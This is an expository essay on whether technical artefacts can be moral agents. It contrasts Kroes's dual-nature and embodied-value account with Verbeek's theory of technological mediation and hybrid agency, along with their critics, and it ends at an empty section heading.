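# Peter Kroes and Peter-Paul Verbeek on whether technical artefacts can be moral agents

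## Kroes's account of what a technical artefact is (2006 to 2012)

A technical artefact is a physical object that people make to serve a practical function, such as a knife or a speed bump. Philosophers of technology disagree about whether such an object can be a moral agent, or whether only the people who make and use it can. Peter Kroes, of Delft University of Technology, holds that technical artefacts depend on human intentions and can carry moral value, but he does not treat them as agents. Peter-Paul Verbeek, who worked at the University of Twente when he and Kroes edited a book on the subject, holds that technologies in use shape what people perceive and choose, which he calls technological mediation. He concludes that moral agency arises in humans and things together.

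The dispute was already under way in the mid-2000s. Ibo van de Poel and Kroes (2006) wrote in *Technology and Normativity* that the moral agency of artefacts was attracting more and more attention, and that it had been one of the main topics at a workshop at the University of Virginia in October 2004. The 2014 book included both defenders and opponents of artefact agency.

A moral agent, in the sense used here, is a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Moral significance is a much weaker condition, which something meets if it matters at all in moral evaluation. For example, a poisoned well matters a great deal when villagers ask who caused a death, even though they don't blame the well.

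According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, standard accounts in moral philosophy connect moral agency closely with intentional agency, and often with the capacity for moral reasoning and responsibility too. An intention is an aim on which someone acts. Carl Mitcham, in his chapter "Agency in Humans and in Artifacts", repeats Wittgenstein's contrast between an arm going up and a person raising it; only the second is an action. "Intentionality" has two uses. In the theory of action it means the capacity to have intentions. In phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, it means the directedness of experience towards something, as fear of a dog is directed at the dog. Kroes's account depends on the first sense. Verbeek, who comes out of the phenomenological tradition, also draws on the second.

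### The traditional view

Kroes and Verbeek both wrote against a background that they describe, in the introduction to *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, as traditional ethical thinking. On this view, moral judgment applies only to agents and their acts. A town council can act rightly or wrongly in putting in a speed bump, and a man can act wrongly in firing a gun, but it is a category mistake to call the speed bump or the gun itself morally good or bad.

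This is stricter than the familiar claim that guns don't kill people, people do. That slogan expresses the neutrality thesis, which says that artefacts have no moral value and that only their use is good or bad. A traditionalist, as Kroes and Verbeek present the position, rejects "neutral" along with "good" and "bad", since all three judge artefacts morally and artefacts cannot be judged that way. They name no philosopher who defends this position, so it is probably best read as the default view from which the debate starts.

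Anyone who starts from there and still wants to bring artefacts into ethics could make the obvious argument that artefacts act in a way that resembles human action closely enough to matter morally. Kroes and Verbeek warn that this argument is not easy to make, because it requires rethinking what agency and morality are. Kroes's own work had begun with a different question, about what sort of thing an artefact is.

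### Structure and function

Kroes's account grew out of a research programme at Delft. In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) observed that people describe the world in two ways, as physical objects that push and heat one another and as agents who represent the world and act in it. A screwdriver needs both descriptions. A record of its mass, hardness and shape, however precise, would not include the fact that it is for driving screws, because physics has no concept of being for something. But "for driving screws" is also an incomplete description, since a screwdriver made of candle wax could not drive screws. Kroes and his colleagues use the term "dual nature" for the thesis that an artefact is both a physical structure and the bearer of a function that depends on human intentions.

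Kroes and Meijers support the thesis by pointing out that we judge whether artefacts succeed or fail. A screwdriver can do its job well or badly, whereas physics describes how a steel rod, considered only as steel, bends under a certain load, but not whether it should. They also distinguish their problem from one in the philosophy of mind, where philosophers worry that a complete brain science might make talk of beliefs and desires superfluous. They argue that artefacts need both a physical and a functional description.

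Kroes later argued, in *Engineering and the dual nature of technical artefacts* (2010), that the way engineers describe artefacts is evidence of the artefacts' dual nature. Kroes's companion article of the same year, *Theories of Technical Functions*, gives more detail. At the start of a project, an engineer describes the artefact as a black box, stating what goes in and what should come out. The structural description covers what is inside the box. A factory cannot build from a blueprint that describes some component only by its function, because nobody yet knows what that component is, and a purely structural description leaves out what the artefact is for. Kroes concludes that functional properties depend on both physical properties and human intentions, and that they do not reduce to structural properties.

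A sceptic could accept that engineers need two ways of talking about an object but deny that the object itself has two natures. Kroes's examples support his view better than this argument from how engineers talk. In them, some objects with suitable physical properties for a kind of artefact don't belong to that kind, while some with unsuitable properties do.

The tidiest statement of the account came a little later, in van de Poel and Kroes's chapter for the 2014 volume, "Can Technology Embody Values?". For an artefact x to have the function F, van de Poel and Kroes say, at least two things must hold:

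1. The designers of x intended F to be its function; they designed x for F.
2. x has the capacity to realise F in appropriate circumstances.

These are minimum requirements, so an artefact might meet both and still not have the function. Function here means what the artefact is for, which is much narrower than everything it does. A car carries people, pollutes the air and makes a noise, but only carrying people is its function.

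On Kroes's account, an artefact's physical features are intrinsic to it, but its function is a relation between the object and some people. Two objects could therefore be identical atom for atom and differ in function. This distinction matters for the rest of the dispute.

### Whose intentions count

Many people have intentions about a given object, so Kroes has to specify which intentions fix its function. On John Searle's permissive theory, an object is a screwdriver because people use it as one, made it to be one, or regard it as one. Kroes objects that someone without tools can turn a loose screw with the edge of a coin. In Kroes's terms, this person has successfully assigned the coin a function, but the coin has not become a screwdriver.

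Assigning a function is something a person does to an object, and it can succeed or fail, whereas ascribing a function is making a claim about the object that is true or false. An archaeologist who digs up a tool and says "this was for scraping hides" ascribes a function, and whether she is right depends on what function people assigned to it long ago. A successful assignment does not always settle what a thing is, since the coin is still a coin during the half minute it is used as a screwdriver.

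Kroes argues that designers do something different, because they determine the physical structure with the function in view. He contrasts engineered objects with stones that a walker finds in a brook and uses as stepping stones. An engineer has to find or construct the right contents for the black box, and the finished object is the physical realisation of that design. Unlike the walker's intention, the designer's intention therefore explains why the object has its physical structure.

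Kroes does not give a finished argument for this in his 2010 article. He allows that the assignment might come from an individual or from a social group, and he mentions a possible theory on which a solitary inventor, a Robinson Crusoe, could not create a new kind of artefact. By 2014 the choice is firm, though van de Poel and Kroes state it as an assumption and refer readers to Kroes's 2012 book for the details. They add that an artefact's function would depend on human beings whichever group's intentions determined it, which is the point that matters for the question of moral agency.

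The designer's intention is not enough either. Many inventors have intended to build a perpetual motion machine, but no such machine exists. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes a family of theories on which an artefact is whatever its original author intended it to be. Kroes's account does not belong to that family because of his second condition.

In *Produced to Use* (2009), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who also worked within the Dutch discussion of artefacts, start instead from use plans. A use plan is a series of considered actions, some of them involving objects, by which a person tries to reach a goal, such as putting water in the pot and grounds in the filter to make coffee. They define an object's function in terms of such a plan, as a capacity that someone justifiably believes will help the plan succeed, where the plan has passed from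 a designer to its users. Their best example is aspirin. The same tablet is a painkiller when someone takes a high dose for a headache and a blood thinner when someone takes a low dose every day, because the two plans have different goals.

On its own, the plan-based view makes river water an artefact whenever a power station uses it for cooling, and Houkes and Vermaas accept that this sounds wrong. They conclude that human making separates artefacts from natural objects, while use plans sort artefacts into kinds. Designers remain important because designing is mainly working out a plan and communicating it, and the plans of acknowledged designers usually set the standard for proper use. A screwdriver used to lever open a paint tin is therefore still a screwdriver. This makes the view closer to Kroes's than it first appears. Kroes ties the designer's intention to the object, which is for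 F, whereas Houkes and Vermaas tie it to a course of action in which the object has a part. On their view, a new course of action can give an old object a new kind, as when people take aspirin daily in low doses. A strict designer account would have to treat that use as a second act of design.

### A knife, a stone and a broken knife

Suppose a cutler makes a knife for cutting bread, and it cuts bread. Both conditions hold, and cutting is its function.

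Now suppose a walker picks up a stone on a beach, split by frost, with an edge that cuts bread equally well. The capacity is there. No designer intended anything, so the first condition fails, and the stone does not have the function of cutting however long the walker goes on slicing with it. It is in the position of the coin. If a toolmaker chips another stone to exactly the same shape in order to cut with it, the first condition holds and that second stone is an artefact, although no measurement of the two edges would tell them apart. (It may still not be a knife. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a wire or a water jet can also cut, and a knife is one particular way of making a cutter.)

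A knife whose blade has snapped off at the handle is a harder case. Its designer intended it to cut, but it no longer can, so on a literal reading of the second condition cutting is no longer its function. Most people would still call it a broken knife. Kroes likewise says that a television set with a dead switch is a malfunctioning television set. He infers that an artefact can belong to a kind without having the right physical capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the condition he and van de Poel later wrote down.

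One way to ease the strain is to read "appropriate circumstances" as including circumstances after a repair. That works for the switch but poorly for the blade, because a good smith can make almost any lump of steel cut eventually. In a paper that van de Poel and Kroes introduced in 2006, Françoise Longy proposed that having the function makes it probable, but not certain, that an object has the capacity. Houkes and Vermaas draw the line where carrying out the use plan becomes impossible or generally irrational, so a car wrecked beyond repair is no longer a car. In 2010, Kroes called spelling out the conditions a hard problem that remained to be solved.

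The case still supports the first half of Kroes's account. On a widely held view, a thing malfunctions when it doesn't do what someone intended it to do. Without the cutler's intention, there would be a handle and a strip of steel, and neither would be malfunctioning.

An artefact can also go wrong without malfunctioning. In *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, Vaesen (2011) objects that Kroes and his colleagues treat the intentional side of an artefact as if it consisted only of function. His example is the Tricho System of the 1920s, which used X-rays to remove unwanted facial hair. It worked as intended but also caused skin cancer. People also want artefacts to be safe, cheap or pleasant to look at, and Vaesen thinks these wishes shape the object as surely as its function does. He offers this as an addition to the dual nature thesis, which seems right,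 since the thesis does not require reducing the intentional side to function.

Vaesen's example also shows how little the account so far has to do with morality. Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish what engineers ought to do from what artefacts ought to do, and the second "ought" need not be moral. A television set ought to show a picture, and its owner may be annoyed when it doesn't, but the set has done nothing morally wrong. In *Technical Artefacts*, Kroes (2012) goes on to argue that artefacts have "inherent moral significance" because of their dual nature, though an artefact can have such significance without being an agent. This argument led to his work on values that designers build into things.

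The dual nature account implies that there are no artefacts without human intentions, but this does not by itself show that artefacts cannot be agents in their own right. That conclusion needs the further premise that a thing which owes its purpose to others cannot have aims of its own. Neither of the two conditions supplies this premise, because they concern how an object comes to have a function, not what a being must be able to do to count as an agent. On the standard accounts, a knife is not a moral agent because it has no intentions and cannot weigh reasons, and the same is true of the sharp stone on the beach, which nobody designed.

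## Verbeek's claim that technologies share in moral agency, and his critics (2005 to 2014)

Verbeek agrees that a knife has no mind and forms no intentions, but he thinks tools affect what people notice, want and regard as a choice before they form an intention. He therefore objects to the standard picture, in which a person forms an intention, weighs the reasons for it and then reaches for a tool. He set out this view in two books, *What Things Do* (2005) and *Moralizing Technology* (2011), and in several papers between them.

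### Mediation

Verbeek (2008) explains in *Morality in Design* that mediation covers both how a technology's users act and what they perceive. He took the two parts of this idea from different people.

The half about action comes from Bruno Latour, a French anthropologist and philosopher who studied people and things as members of a single network. Latour and Madeleine Akrich used the word "script", as in a film script, for the behaviour that an object calls for. The script of a speed bump is to slow down before reaching it. Dutch supermarkets fit their trolleys with a coin lock so that shoppers return them. Latour analysed shootings in the same way, as Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018) describe in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts*. A man wants revenge, a gun can fire, and the killing is a new course of action that the two produce together.

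The half about perception comes from Don Ihde, the American philosopher who began postphenomenology, the study of relations between humans, technologies and the world. Ihde pointed out that instruments amplify some aspects of a thing and reduce others. A thermal camera shows where a house is losing heat, which is invisible to the naked eye, but it doesn't show the colour of the front door. Ihde also held that technologies are "multistable", meaning that the same device can be used in quite different ways. The first cars reached only 15 km/h, and people drove them for sport, or for their health because they thought the "thin air" at that speed was good for diseased lungs.

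### The ultrasound scan

Verbeek's main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, the subject of *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008). He thinks a scan changes what the child is for its parents, as well as making the child visible.

First, the image separates the fetus from the woman carrying it. Arzroomchilar and Novotný note that on the screen the fetus looks as big as a newborn and seems to float freely in space, though it is much smaller and lies inside its mother. Parents and doctors can then make decisions about it as a separate being.

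Doctors can also use the scan to measure the thickness of the fold at the back of the neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome, and to detect neural tube defects. This makes the fetus a possible patient. Where abortion is available, a congenital disease becomes suffering that the parents could have prevented, so expectant parents now have to choose whether to have this child. They cannot avoid the choice by declining the scan, because declining is also a decision. In "Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology", his chapter in the 2014 volume, Verbeek mentions "wrongful life" cases, in which children sue their parents or doctors for having let them be born.

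None of this forces anyone to have an abortion, and Verbeek notes that seeing the fetus may discourage abortion by making parents more attached to it. He argues that what used to be fate has become a choice, although nobody planned the change. According to his 2014 chapter, engineers did not develop ultrasound specifically for medical diagnosis, and certainly not to alter how people decide about abortion.

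This is probably too strong. Whoever introduced the neck-fold measurement presumably wanted to tell parents about the risk of Down's syndrome, and could have foreseen what some of them would do with the information. The example better illustrates the wider change, in which parents have to answer even for refusing a test. Verbeek also gives clearer examples of unplanned effects. People put energy-saving bulbs in gardens and on house fronts that had been dark before, which cancelled out the saving. Revolving doors, which are meant to keep out cold air, also prevent people in wheelchairs from entering.

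### The argument of "Morality in Design"

*Morality in Design* turns these observations into an argument about moral agency. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A moral agent needs at least intentionality and some degree of freedom.
2. Technologies help to shape people's intentions and the situations in which they choose.
3. The intentions of designers and users do not fully account for this shaping.
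4. So the intentionality involved is not merely derived from human beings. It belongs to humans and technologies together, and so does freedom.
5. So moral agency is hybrid too.

Verbeek relies on both senses of "intentionality". In the phenomenological sense, an expectant mother's attention is directed at her child through a screen. Because people base their intentions on what they perceive, the screen also affects her intentions in the ordinary sense. Verbeek adds that the Latin *intendere* means "to direct", and that artefacts direct what people do and experience. He grants that artefacts have no consciousness, cannot do anything deliberately and could not play this role without people. He says that, strictly speaking, there is only hybrid intentionality, not technological intentionality.

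Step 3 addresses the possible objection that whatever intentionality a scanner has comes from people. The philosopher John Searle calls such intentionality "derived". For example, ink marks on a page are about Paris only because writers and readers use them that way. Verbeek argues that a scanner's intentionality would be derived if its effect on parents came entirely from what its designers and users intended. Since it does not, he concludes that the intentionality is not derived.

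He treats freedom differently, because he accepts that artefacts have none of their own. But people are not free either, he says, if freedom means the absence of outside influence. How fast someone drives, for example, depends on the width of the road, the power of the engine, and the speed bumps and cameras. Verbeek therefore redefines freedom as people's ability to relate to what determines them. A driver is free in this sense if they realise that a wide road with gentle bends encourages speeding and take this into account. Critics of speed limiters worry that these would make drivers morally lazy, and Verbeek answers that roads and engines already influence how people drive. Since technologies help to create the situations in which people exercise this freedom, he attributes it to associations of humans and artefacts. He likewise attributes agency in a shooting to the gunman and the gun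 together, though he says that this does not deny human responsibility.

The step from 3 to 4 is the weak one. If nobody intended energy-saving bulbs to light up gardens, the natural conclusion is that the result was unintended. It does not follow that the bulbs shared in an intention to produce it. An unplanned side effect need not involve any intentionality, derived or otherwise.

Verbeek's account of freedom is better. In a 2012 symposium on *Moralizing Technology*, which Selinger introduced with *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, van de Poel said that this account convincingly shows how people can be moral agents in a world full of technology. The account does not show that artefacts share in that agency.

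### Four claims and a mountain

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, reconstruct Verbeek's position from his earlier writings as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Artefacts actively help to shape people's being in the world.
2. Humans and technologies no longer exist separately.
3. Technologies have an intentionality.
4. Therefore, moral agency is distributed over humans and artefacts.

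They say that whether the conclusion follows depends on definitions. If intentionality were enough for moral agency, premise 3 alone would establish the conclusion and the other two would be unnecessary, so they doubt that Verbeek means this. They then reject all three premises.

Peterson and Spahn grant that technologies have large and often unforeseeable effects, but think that only the designer or inventor who decides to make or sell a thing is active. Against premise 2, they point out that a solar-powered satellite would last for decades after the last human died. The most promising reading of the premise they can find is that technology blurs the line between subject and object, because it affects how people see the world and themselves. They object that this confuses how people come to hold beliefs with whether those beliefs are justified. The Pope also influences many people's moral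 beliefs, but nobody infers from this that he and they have no separate existence. On intentionality, Verbeek had borrowed Ihde's example of a fountain pen, which slows writers down and gives them time to think over each sentence. Peterson and Spahn reply that a man-made path through an Alpine valley also steers people but has no intentions.

They reject premise 1 too quickly. Attributing all the activity to the designer fits badly with effects that surprised the designer. But they could have accepted the premise, since acid and rivers are active in a legitimate sense without being agents.

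Peterson and Spahn defend what they call the Weak Neutrality Thesis, which holds that artefacts are never moral agents or morally responsible for their effects, but sometimes affect the moral evaluation of an action. Suppose a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, ten million people die, and if it is empty, nothing happens. The bomb makes a moral difference even if the terrorist's intention is the same. Peterson and Spahn reject a strong neutrality thesis, which would deny this. "Neutrality" is an odd name for a view that allows artefacts this much moral significance. Kroes rejects neutrality, but he does not regard artefacts as agents either.

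In the 2012 symposium, Peterson raises the objection that gave Verbeek the most trouble. Verbeek says in *Moralizing Technology* that binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners have a share in intentionality because they help to shape new experiences. Peterson repeats the passage with "mountains" in place of the technologies. The Matterhorn gives climbers experiences they could not otherwise have, so by Verbeek's criterion it also has a share in intentionality. Arzroomchilar and Novotný make the same point with the example of a woman who kills a man she hates, in one case with a gun and in the other with a sharp stone she picks up. Mediation alone does not distinguish the gun from the stone, but the dual nature account does, because it considers the designer's intention.

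Verbeek replies in the symposium and again in the 2014 chapter. He accuses Peterson of assuming that technologies can get moral significance only from human intentions, and cites ultrasound as a counterexample. He adds that artefacts have an "intentional future", because designers can anticipate their effects and redesign them.

The accusation does not fit Peterson's argument. Anthonie Meijers suggested to Peterson that artefacts differ from mountains in having an intentional history, and Peterson doubts that this makes a moral difference. "An intention is no infectious disease," he writes. He objects that, by Verbeek's criterion, the mountain would have moral agency too. Artefacts do differ from mountains in their intentional future, since engineers can redesign a scanner but not the Matterhorn. But this is a difference in what engineers are responsible for, and Peterson could accept it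 without attributing any agency to artefacts.

### The pistol and the prison

Christian Illies and Meijers are closer to Verbeek. In their chapter in the 2014 volume, "Artefacts, Agency, and Action Schemes", they accept that artefacts have effects beyond anyone's control and reject the neutrality thesis. But they argue that if a man and his pistol together formed a moral agent, the pair would be blameworthy, and we rightly do not send the pistol to prison with the murderer. They also object that Verbeek checks only two conditions for moral agency, when a moral agent must also be able to understand what a situation morally demands and act for good moral reasons. In the pair, only the man can do that.

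Verbeek answers that a thing can help shape an action without being open to blame for it. In his view, people take responsibility in situations that technologies have helped create, and they can do so better when they understand how technologies shape those situations. He addresses moral reasoning only in a footnote, where he says that similar arguments would show that it results from an interplay between humans and things.

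In the symposium, Van de Poel made the related argument that even if a human and an artefact together have agency, it doesn't follow that the artefact has any, just as his being able to think doesn't mean that his leg can. He also thinks the debate rests on a false dilemma, because laws and social structures shape behaviour and matter morally, yet nobody needs to call them agents. Verbeek replied that having a share in agency does not make a thing an agent. His reply avoids the fallacy but doesn't explain what the share consists of.

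Illies and Meijers propose to explain how artefacts influence action without giving them a share in moral agency. They define an action scheme as the set of actions available to someone in a situation, each with a certain attractiveness. Their example is a doctor who is late for her night shift and comes to a speed bump. She can still drive fast, but this has become less attractive because it might damage the car. If she is furious with her husband and it is his beloved car, the bump may instead give her a reason to accelerate. A bump's effect on someone's options depends on a combination of physical, social and psychological circumstances, which Illies and Meijers think is why designers find such effects so hard to predict. *How artefacts influence our actions* offers a similar alternative to Latour's and Verbeek's views, in which facts about artefacts change people's reasons for acting.

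Illies and Meijers then distinguish responsibility for an action from "second-order" responsibility for changing other people's options. A doctor who makes a scan is responsible in the ordinary way for how the image affects the parents, such as by reassuring or alarming them. She and the engineers who developed the scanner also have second-order responsibility for the fact that parents must now consider abortion or prenatal treatment. The parents remain fully responsible for what they choose.

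Selinger, Aguilar and Whyte (2011), in *Action Schemes*, found an internal inconsistency in an earlier version of this proposal, and Illies and Meijers replied that their critics had mistaken a list of options for a separate entity with causal powers. Peterson and Spahn object that only actions, not sets of options, can be morally better or worse. They say that if engineers invented a clean and safe source of energy that nobody would ever use, the mere option would not have improved anything. They also point out that changing someone's options is itself an action, so second-order responsibility is really first-order.

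Illies and Meijers answer the objection about sets by saying that moral theories already assess things other than actions, such as motives and character traits. They add that a runaway trolley situation with only two deadly options is worse than one with a harmless third option, which seems right. Peterson and Spahn are probably also right that second-order responsibility is ordinary responsibility for a particular kind of action, but Illies and Meijers could accept this without changing their view much, because engineers would still be responsible for the options they give other people.

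### What remains of hybrid agency

Verbeek begins his 2014 chapter by saying that people asked him at least once a month whether he really thought we should blame cars for traffic accidents. His general answer is that he never called things moral agents in themselves, and that hardly anyone does. But he adds that humans do not have moral agency by themselves either. In his view, it results from interactions between humans and things, and would not exist if either were missing.

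He also distances himself from Latour, who wanted to analyse humans and nonhumans symmetrically, without distinguishing between them at the outset. Verbeek says his own view does not need this symmetry. He holds that humans and things remain distinct but not radically separate, because each helps to make the other what it is.

The disclaimer is consistent with *Morality in Design*, which had already said that artefacts cannot deliberately do anything. But the same paper lists the agency of the artefact beside that of the user and the designer, and *Moralizing Technology* says that people and the technologies they use "share equally in intentionality". Arzroomchilar and Novotný think the disclaimer conflicts with the rest of Verbeek's theory, which they say cannot distinguish human agency from that of artefacts. *From Assigning to Designing Technological Agency*, an early response to *What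 Things Do*, had already asked how the two differ.

Verbeek claims that humans do not have moral agency on their own. Without this claim, his thesis would only be about technology's influence. His main argument for it is that technologies help shape the situations in which people make virtually all moral decisions. This shows that technology is a condition of the decisions people actually make, but not that it is part of whoever makes them. Arzroomchilar and Novotný illustrate this distinction with binoculars, which let someone see a distant view but do not look at anything themselves. People also need oxygen to deliberate, but nobody counts the air as part of a moral agent.

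Brain implants are a better case for Verbeek. His chapter describes a man with Parkinson's disease whose doctors implanted an electrode deep in his brain. His symptoms improved greatly, but he began having affairs and spending too much money, and he didn't realise he had changed until the doctors switched the device off, which left him bedridden again. Verbeek says that the man's intentions while the device was on came from a hybrid, half human and half technology. This is a closer connection than the one between a driver and a road. Yet the device was off when the man finally chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could have it on and be protected from himself. Anyone who thinks this was the decision that counted is relying on agency the man had without the electrode. Verbeek could reply that the implant had created the situation in which the man was choosing, but that would again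 show only that it influenced his choice.

Separating agency from blame also creates a problem. If a moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible, then technologies that share no responsibility do not share in moral agency. Verbeek openly wants a new concept of agency, and says that developing new concepts has always been the core business of philosophers. But if he is using a new concept, his claim does not contradict critics who were using the old one.

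So the 2014 reply mostly weakens the thesis. The remaining claim is that technologies influence moral choices, often profoundly and without anyone having planned it. Peterson and Spahn accept this claim, and Illies and Meijers build on it. Verbeek's practical advice also still holds, because it never depended on hybrid agency. He wants designers to make an educated guess about how people will use a product and how it will affect their decisions. Illies and Meijers ask for much the same, while treating the parents who look at the scan as moral agents in their own right.

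## Kroes's alternative of moral value without moral agency (from 2012)

Kroes agrees with Verbeek that artefacts matter morally, but he explains this by their dual nature. If human intentions help to make something a technical artefact, then its purpose is part of what it is, and a purpose can be good or bad. He discusses this in "The moral significance of technical artefacts", the last chapter of his 2012 book. According to the publisher's summary, Kroes considers whether artefacts can be morally good or bad by themselves because of how they influence human life. He planned to raise the same question, "time permitting", in a lecture for Dutch engineers, according to KIVI's *engineering philosophy in dual naturetradition*. That announcement lists the book he was editing with Verbeek as *Technical artefacts and moral agency*, but the published title left out "agency".

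Neither text takes a position on whether artefacts are agents. Kroes comes closer to one in the introduction to the 2014 volume, where he and Verbeek describe two ways of bringing artefacts into ethics. One is to attribute moral agency to them. The other is to say that they embody values, which at first sight is less revolutionary because it "does not involve the attribution of moral agency". Kroes took the second, and readers can only infer from that choice that he denies artefacts are agents. Others in the volume explicitly deny that they are. Philip Brey, for example, argues that talk of artefacts as moral agents obscures important differences between them and people, and he prefers to study the moral roles artefacts play.

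The inference fails because a thing can owe its function to people and still have intentions of its own. A guide dog, for example, has a job only because people trained it for one, but it also has aims of its own, such as getting food. The inference is tempting because Kroes makes so much depend on human intentions.

### Which values an artefact could embody

Kroes worked out the value account with Ibo van de Poel in their 2014 chapter. They start from value sensitive design, an approach in which engineers try to build moral values into a product from the beginning. This approach assumes that artefacts can embody values, which contradicts the neutrality thesis that they cannot. To refute the thesis, van de Poel and Kroes need only show that some artefacts embody values, even if others are neutral.

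They first have to say what kind of value they mean. A thing has final value for its own sake and instrumental value as a means to something else. Its intrinsic value depends only on its own properties, whereas its extrinsic value depends on its relations to other things. The philosopher G. E. Moore assumed that only final values could be intrinsic, and Christine Korsgaard separated the two distinctions in 1983. A wedding ring, for example, can have a value that is both final and extrinsic. A daughter may treasure her mother's ring for its own sake, but only because it was her mother's, so an exact copy could not replace it.

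Instrumental value can't be used to test neutrality, because most defenders of neutrality agree that knives are useful. Van de Poel and Kroes even doubt that instrumental value is a kind of value. They assume that if something is valuable, people have reasons to respond to it positively, for instance by protecting or admiring it. A knife that is good for cutting gives people a reason to use it only if they have a reason to cut something, and in their view wanting to cut is not such a reason. Many readers will object to this, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

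Intrinsic final value is no better as a test. An artefact's function is a relation to people, so any intrinsic value would have to come from its physical properties alone. Hardly anyone thinks a shaped strip of steel has moral value merely as steel. On this reading the neutrality thesis is true, but it applies to artefacts only as physical objects.

The remaining values, like the ring's, are final and extrinsic. Van de Poel and Kroes set aside the easy examples of these, such as the guillotine that killed Louis XVI. It may have historical value, but that value comes from its most famous victim rather than its design. They adapt the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's distinction between the features that generate a value, which he calls its resultance base, and the wider circumstances that help or hinder them. For an artefact, they count only its designed properties as the resultance base. The neutrality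 thesis then becomes the claim that designed properties can never generate a moral value of this kind.

### Dikes, knives and speed bumps

Their first counterexample is a sea dike. Its function is to keep the land behind it from flooding, and they argue that this can hardly be separated from the safety of the people who live there, which they take to be a final value. A knife, by contrast, may contribute to someone's health by cutting bread, but health is not part of its function, and cutlers do not normally design for it. Similarly, museums use hygrometers to protect paintings, but a hygrometer's function is to measure humidity.

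A defender of neutrality could reply that the contrast depends on how one describes the function. One could say that a dike holds back water, which happens to make people safe, or that a kitchen knife is for feeding a family. Van de Poel and Kroes have a good answer for the dike, because engineers design dikes to legal norms based on safety. This evidence comes from the design process, so it doesn't depend on how one describes the function.

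The speed bump example is less convincing. Van de Poel and Kroes say that because the bump's function is tied to traffic safety, it gives drivers a reason to slow down beyond the discomfort of hitting it fast. They grant that drivers in a residential street should slow down anyway, but claim that the bump adds a further reason. It is hard to see what that reason is. A driver who slows for the children on the pavement has responded to everything that matters, whether or not she thinks about the bump's purpose. The bump may still embody safety, since the council put it there for that purpose and it works, but the argument from drivers' reasons doesn't establish this.

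An artefact can also embody a value that lies outside its function. The function of a chemical plant is to produce chemicals, but engineers can also design it to make accidents unlikely. In the most famous example, the value is morally bad. According to Langdon Winner, the New York city builder Robert Moses made the overpasses on the Long Island parkways too low for buses to keep Black people, most of whom had no cars, away from the beaches. Historians dispute both the motive and the effect. Van de Poel and Kroes accept the story for the sake of argument and conclude that such overpasses would embody racism.

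From these cases they derive a general condition. An artefact x embodies a final value G if:

1. x can bring about or promote G in the right circumstances, thanks to the properties that its designers gave it, and
2. it can do so because they designed it for G.

Good intentions are therefore not enough. If a pacemaker is so badly designed that it is more likely to kill patients than to save them, we may admire its designers' aims, but we have no reason to admire the pacemaker. The word "because" also excludes luck, as when designers try and fail to make a product safe, but an unrelated quirk of the product happens to prevent accidents.

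Van de Poel and Kroes accordingly distinguish three values. The intended value is what the designers hope to build in and to see in practice. The embodied value is what the artefact can achieve because they designed it to, and the realized value is what it brings about in use. The bad pacemaker's designers intended to save lives, but the device does not embody that value. A speed bump on a racetrack, where it tests the drivers' skill, embodies traffic safety without realizing it. These are simple objects, but Van de Poel later extended the account to AI systems. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) points out that most arguments against neutrality have relied on technologies without AI.

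### Effects that nobody designed

Van de Poel and Kroes do not apply their terms to Verbeek's ultrasound scan, but it is easy to do so. If Verbeek is right that no engineer set out to change how parents decide about a pregnancy, then the new choice, with the relief or anguish it brings, belongs to the scanner's realized value and not to its embodied value. The condition doesn't prove this, because they present it as sufficient and leave open whether it is also necessary. But they add that side effects in general do not seem enough for ascribing a value to the artefact that causes them, and the scan's effect on parents is such a side effect.

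This is a good answer to Verbeek's argument for hybrid agency. He reasoned that the scanner's intentionality could not come wholly from people, since nobody had intended what it did to parents. With the notion of realized value, one can say that the scanner had a morally significant effect nobody planned, without having to account for any further intentionality.

It also concedes a good deal. If the scan has changed what parents have to answer for, then, as Verbeek says, much of what matters morally about the scanner has nothing to do with what its designers wanted. The value account adds little here, because "realized value" only names the outcome, whereas Verbeek at least describes how an image on a screen turns a fetus into a patient. For effects that nobody designed, van de Poel and Kroes end up close to the position they set out to refute, because they too find the good or bad in the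 use of the artefact and not in the artefact itself.

Moses's overpasses show a drawback of this account. If a second planner built identical ones merely to save money, buses could not get under either set, and a family without a car would have the same complaint about both, but on this account only the first set would embody racism. Van de Poel and Kroes could say that the second planner was careless and that his overpasses bring about an injustice in use. That would be enough for a highway department deciding which overpasses to rebuild, though someone writing a plaque about them would also want to know the motive.

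Another unplanned effect fits the scheme less well. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, argues that remotely operated drones have forced people to reconsider what courage in war consists of. Soldiers on the ground risk their lives for what they think is right, so physical and moral courage go together. A drone operator can refuse an immoral order, which takes moral courage, but normally runs no physical risk. It makes little sense to ask how much courage drones bring about, because they have changed what counts as courage. Verbeek's theory of mediation accounts for such changes better than a scheme that treats the value as fixed.

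Kroes and Verbeek therefore use different cases to reject the view that artefacts are morally neutral. Kroes appeals to artefacts that do what they were designed to do, and Verbeek mostly to artefacts that do something else. Arzroomchilar and Novotný report that Verbeek faults traditional ethics for assuming that artefacts' relevance to morality depends entirely on human beings. Kroes keeps much of that assumption, since in his account with van de Poel, embodied value starts from a designer's purpose, although the physical object must be able to serve it.

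In practice, Verbeek's advice to designers is similar to that of Van de Poel and Kroes, who want designers to anticipate how people will actually use a product, check afterwards which values it brings about, and use what they learn in the next design. Suppose an engineer reads Verbeek and redesigns the scanning software so that parents can decide beforehand which findings they want to hear about. If the redesign works, the new scanner embodies respect for the parents' choice, which the old one at best brought about by accident.

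### Whose intentions, and for how long

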